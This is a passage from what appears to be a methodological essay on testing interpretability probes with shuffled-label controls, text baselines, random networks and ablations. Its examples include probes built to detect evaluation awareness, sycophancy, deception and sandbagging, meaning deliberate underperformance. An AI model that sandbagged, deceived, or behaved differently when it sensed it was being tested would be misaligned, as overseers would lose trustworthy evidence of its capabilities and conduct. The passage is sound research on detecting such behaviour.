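Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used lower thresholds, one for each layer, and required the score to stay above them for several layers in a row. They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and used each shuffle at all 48 layers. This gives 100 null curves, each showing a probe's scores on shuffled labels across the layers. To measure how often a rule gives a false positive, they tested each curve against thresholds calculated from the other 99.

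| Rule | Null curves with a false start |
|---|---|
| One layer above its threshold | about 70% |
| Three layers in a row | 12 to 17% |
| Five layers in a row | 4 to 7% |

If the layers were independent, the one-layer rule would fail about 91% of the time, and three layers in a row would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of curves. The actual rate for three layers is more than 20 times that, because when one layer scores high by chance, the next tends to as well. Shuffling separately at each layer would have hidden this dependence and made the three-layer rule look very safe.

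They had already chosen the five-layer rule using artificial data. In one test, a weak signal began at stage 20 of 65, and the stages were strongly correlated. The three-layer rule placed the start at stage 1, while the five-layer rule correctly placed it at stage 20. The number five is specific to this setting, so a network with a different correlation between layers would need its own calibration.

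The calibration covers only curves with no signal. When there is a signal, a rule of this kind can still place its start slightly too early, since two layers that cross the threshold by chance just before the true start and three real ones after it also make five in a row. A weak signal also tends to cross the threshold later than a strong one that starts at the same layer, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out, so a difference in measured starting layers may only reflect a difference in strength.

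Binding pockets were detectable at all 48 layers in each of the four groups of proteins, so the rule gave the first layer as the start for every group. With 100 shuffles per layer, this supports the claim that the information is present throughout, but it doesn't show the order in which the groups acquire it.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher can avoid the max-statistic by choosing the layer on one set of examples and testing it on another. Ordinary controls are then enough because the test involves only one probe, but each set of examples is smaller.

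Suppose we have 32 finished probes, with 100 positive and 100 negative examples for choosing the best probe and testing it. Using half the examples to choose leaves 50 of each class for the test, which gives a threshold of about 0.595. Using all of them with the max-statistic gives a threshold between 0.567 and 0.621, depending on how strongly the layers are correlated. Splitting therefore wastes data when the layers are highly correlated, but gives a lower threshold when they are nearly independent, though it may pick a worse layer.

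Choosing the layer by nested cross-validation wastes less data, because every example is still used for testing. When Chiu and Liu reanalysed their results this way, AUROC fell by 0.01 on average and by 0.07 at most. Selection therefore had little effect on most of their scores, but the largest drop equals the gap between their lowest real score and their highest control score.

The medical study also compared ways of choosing a layer. When it used the layer that scored best on the test examples for each writing style, AUROC averaged 0.095 lower for the other three styles than for textbook prose. When it used the best layer for textbook prose for every style, the drop was 0.160. Some of the extra 0.065 is luck that the first method counted as performance, but some probably reflects a real difference between styles, because the best layer for textbook prose may not be the best for clinical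 notes.

Separate data also give a fairer estimate of how good the probe is. The max-statistic corrects the p-value but not any inflation that selection adds to the reported AUROC. Subtracting the controls' average excess over 0.5 would usually correct too much. When one layer is clearly better than the rest, the researcher would have chosen it anyway, so selection adds very little to its score.

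Fresh data also address choices that the max-statistic test misses, because that test can only repeat a search that the researcher has written down. Alve notes that no permutation test can correct for choices made while developing the analysis, after seeing earlier results, and that only a new sample or a preregistered plan can deal with those.

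## What beating the controls does not show

The null hypothesis of a shuffled-label test is that the labels are independent of the activations. If a probe beats its controls, we have reason to reject that hypothesis and conclude that something in these activations is associated with the labels in this dataset. The test doesn't show what that something is, where it comes from or whether the model uses it.

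A probe can also beat the controls when the association is weak. With 1,600 positives and 1,472 negatives, chance AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.010, so a probe that scores 0.53 has a p-value of about 0.002. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) found that label-shuffling tests rejected their null hypothesis most of the time, even where the class structure was weak.

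### Shuffling features within classes

Ojala and Garriga also studied a test of whether a classifier exploits dependencies between features. The test keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. This preserves each feature's relationship to the label but breaks its relationship to the other features within a class.

Suppose one activation value equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and another value contains only that same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label exactly, so a linear probe can reach an AUROC of 1. After the within-class shuffle, the noise in the two values no longer matches, so the best probe uses only the first value and reaches an AUROC of about 0.68. Shuffling the labels instead would give 0.5. Comparing the three numbers shows how much of the probe's success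 depends on combining features.

The test is harder to interpret for activations than for, say, medical measurements. If 100 activation values were all copies of the first one above, the real probe would score 0.68, but the controls would score close to 1, because shuffling within classes would give each copy independent noise that a probe could average out. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activations changes which values count as features even though it doesn't change what a linear probe can find.

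This test doesn't reveal the source of the association either. If the activations reflect a cue in the text that correlates with the label, each feature still reflects that cue after the shuffle.

### Cues in the text

In 2026 a researcher audited their own probe, which was meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00, but a single tag in the prompt indicated which condition the model was in. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed that the probe depended on the tag.

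Deleting the tag doesn't establish the researcher's conclusion that the probe was detecting the tag rather than a belief. The tag was the model's only reason to believe one thing or the other, so a perfect detector of the belief would also have fallen to 0.50. Expressing the same condition in different words would be a better test. The audit does show that the original score of 1.00 was no evidence of a belief, since a simple text search for the tag would have scored the same.

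Researchers can make this comparison routinely by training a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words alone, and comparing its score with the probe's. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) did this for probes that detect sycophantic answers, using a classifier based on weighted word counts. On answers from Gemma 3 12B, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes.

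The larger gap shows only that the probe does better than a classifier that ignores word order, and a stronger text classifier might close the gap. The paper takes it as a sign that Llama's activations contain some information that is not in the text, but that can't be literally true if the model computes its activations from the text.

Braun argues that a study comparing two sets of items needs both a randomized-label control and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets. Braun's example is research on whether a model saw particular texts during training. Many datasets contrast texts from before and after the model's training cutoff, and Das and colleagues found that a classifier with no access to the model could often tell them apart. A probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on one such dataset. Other researchers had deliberately trained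 models on test questions, with the seen and unseen questions coming from the same source. On those models, the probe's AUROC was 0.540 for questions seen once and 0.519 for questions seen twice.

Some probes pass a demanding version of this check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify the capabilities that a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes classified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings. Such a test set is more informative than an ordinary one because a probe that relies on surface cues should do badly on it.

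### Matched prompts

Shuffling labels within strata can control for a cue such as length, provided both labels occur at each length. If the cue always predicts the label, the researcher needs new examples where it doesn't.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such examples for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. These probes usually learn from benchmark questions on one side and ordinary chats on the other, so a probe may simply recognize the format of a benchmark. Devbunova had another model rewrite chats as benchmark questions and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational tests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that a probe on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests:

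| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications matched the prompt format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe almost never classified chats as tests when they were rewritten in an academic style but without the benchmark format.

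The evidence is too weak to conclude, as Devbunova does, that the probe trained on all four kinds of prompt learned the underlying concept. Separating format from label removed one shortcut but may have left others. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognize the sources. When Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, they classified every one as ordinary use.

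### What an untrained network already provides

Even if the probe detects the intended property, the model may not have learned to represent it. A probe can beat its shuffled-label controls on a network with random weights, because such a network still gives different words different vectors, and the probe can learn from its own training labels that "wonderful" tends to appear in positive reviews.

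*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), revised in November 2026, argues for testing against randomized networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. Correcting for multiple tests, as the max-statistic does, solves that problem but doesn't help when a random network really carries information about the label.

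The proposed test keeps the real labels and trains the same probe on many randomized versions of the network. The p-value is again (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b now counts the randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one. (Hewitt and Liang had also included an untrained network as a baseline in 2019.)

For film reviews, the paper trained sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences at every layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. At every layer, the trained model's probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers did. This comparison measures what training added. The other layers still carry information about parts of speech, as the paper points out, because much of it is available from the words and random layers preserve it.

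The choice of what to randomize matters. In a third experiment, on the coordinates of places, the paper kept the word embeddings of Pythia-160M (the vectors that enter its first layer) and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, this fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained, although much of what a probe could read was already in the embeddings.

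The paper also lists random rotations of the activations among its inexpensive controls. These are no use for an ordinary linear probe at the rotated layer, because a retrained probe can rotate its weights to match and get exactly the same score. (Rescaling each coordinate before training can change this slightly.)

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into supposedly interpretable features, have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that they often score about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

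### Random directions are a low bar

Some studies compare a probe with random directions in the same activations, as Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did for six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Their probe direction was the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 pairs, one framed as ordinary use and the other as an evaluation. They tested whether it separated 100 real chats from 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 on every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. They concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

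The average AUROC of random directions would be 0.5 even if the two kinds of prompt had completely different activations. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so only the spread of the scores is informative.

Even scoring outside the spread of random directions is a low bar in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose two classes differ by 10 standard deviations along one direction, and the activations vary equally in all 4,096. A probe along that direction separates the classes perfectly. A random direction typically captures only 1/64 of the difference, or 0.16 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.54 or 0.46, depending on its sign. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the random scores may spread more widely, but a handful of random directions is still easy to beat.

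The two controls also test different things. Scoring random directions on the real labels tests whether the probe's direction is better than an arbitrary one. Random directions aren't trained, so this control can't reveal a leak or show how well the training procedure fits noise. Shuffling the test labels tests whether the probe's ranking of these examples could be luck. With 100 examples of each class, the null standard deviation is 0.041, so a score of 0.7 is almost five standard deviations above chance. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for Heidari and colleagues' results, even for the best of several dozen layers.

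It is less clear that the probes detect evaluation awareness, because the chats and benchmark prompts also differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate because the 16 training pairs were closely matched, but a direction learned from matched pairs can still respond to other differences in the test data. On one model, Nemotron3-49B, the probe usually ranked chats and benchmark prompts in the wrong order in the middle layers when averaged over all tokens, with an AUROC of about 0.3, and which group scored higher depended on the benchmark.

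Random directions were more useful in another part of the same study, where Heidari and colleagues measured whether the probe's score predicted how strongly a model's output showed awareness of being tested. They compared each model's highest correlation in any layer with the highest for random directions, ignoring signs so that positive and negative results no longer cancelled out. Two of the six models exceeded this baseline, with 0.188 (the highest of the six) against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124. The other four fell below it. Without the baseline, their correlations might have looked like weak evidence of a connection.

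### Whether the model uses the information

A model can contain information that does not affect its behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, such as when they treat a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that probe accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important a property is to the model's task. Their method, amnesic probing, removes the information that probes can find and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

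The simplest intervention is steering, which adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model is writing. Heidari and colleagues found that steering towards "evaluation" made some models' outputs show more awareness of being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increase was about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. So a direction whose score barely predicted this behaviour could still change it. But this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered.

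Researchers often test whether a model needs the information by deleting the probe's direction and measuring how much the model's performance falls. *Refit the Probe* shows why this test can mislead whether or not performance falls. Suppose the activations store the same yes-or-no answer in two places, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still available. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the answer.

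The same thing happened in the paper's experiments on small networks. In a transformer that tracks bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe still scored 1.000. The paper therefore deletes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and compares the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the task accuracy, while random deletions removed less than 3%. One of the single-direction tests had shown a drop of only 0.02%.

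These results are good evidence that the models relied on the deleted directions. But those directions may also carry other information, and the method can't guarantee that it removes anything stored nonlinearly. The paper also found that probes in the pretrained models scored highest several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so the layer where a probe scores highest is a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

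### New data

A shuffled-label test covers only the dataset it is run on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained truth probes on several kinds of true and false statement with Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own dataset. One probe, trained on a setup in which expectations about lying were inverted, scored only about 0.28 on five other types of truth, which means it ranked false statements above true ones most of the time. It would almost certainly have beaten its shuffled-label controls on the original data.

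A probe can also transfer better to some tests of apparently similar behaviour than to others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing examples. The probe scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

To support a claim about new data, the researcher has to test the finished probe on that data. Shuffling the new labels then shows whether the probe's score could be due to chance. The result applies only to that dataset, so it is better to test on several different datasets.

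### Why it is still worth running

The shuffled-label control is still worth running despite these limits. Text-only baselines, untrained networks and interventions all help to explain an association, but it makes little sense to explain one that may be due to chance. An AUROC of 0.6 on 20 examples of each class, for example, could easily be chance.

The control takes fairly little compute, and it catches mistakes that the other checks can miss. For example, a leak from selecting features before cross-validation could help a probe beat both a text classifier and a set of random directions.

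If a probe fails the test, its score can't support claims about what the model represents, though the study may have other evidence.

### Why failure does not prove absence

A probe may fail because the dataset is too small. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.65, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited number of new examples. The table gives its approximate chance of passing at the 0.05 level with unlimited shuffles:

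| Test examples per class | AUROC needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.65 | 49% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 98% |

With 20 examples per class, a real association of this size fails to beat the controls about half the time. More shuffles would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the number of examples. An observed AUROC of 0.55 on such a test set has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.73, so it is compatible with both no association and a fairly strong one.

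Too little training data can have the same effect. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, the probe may find a poor direction even though a good one exists. A larger test set would then only give a more accurate score for the poor direction.

The researcher may also have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong kind of probe. Braun notes that a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen point. In the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B, for example, the probe was near chance at the last token, but averaging over all tokens revealed a difference between the two kinds of prompt, though in the reverse direction.

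Failure on new data is just as hard to interpret. The sandbagging score of 0.606 rose to 0.662 when the study restricted the probe to selected components of the activations, and a greedy search that served as an upper bound reached 0.832. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one, including those where narrower probes had failed. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked across the datasets, which training on the narrower sets had not found.
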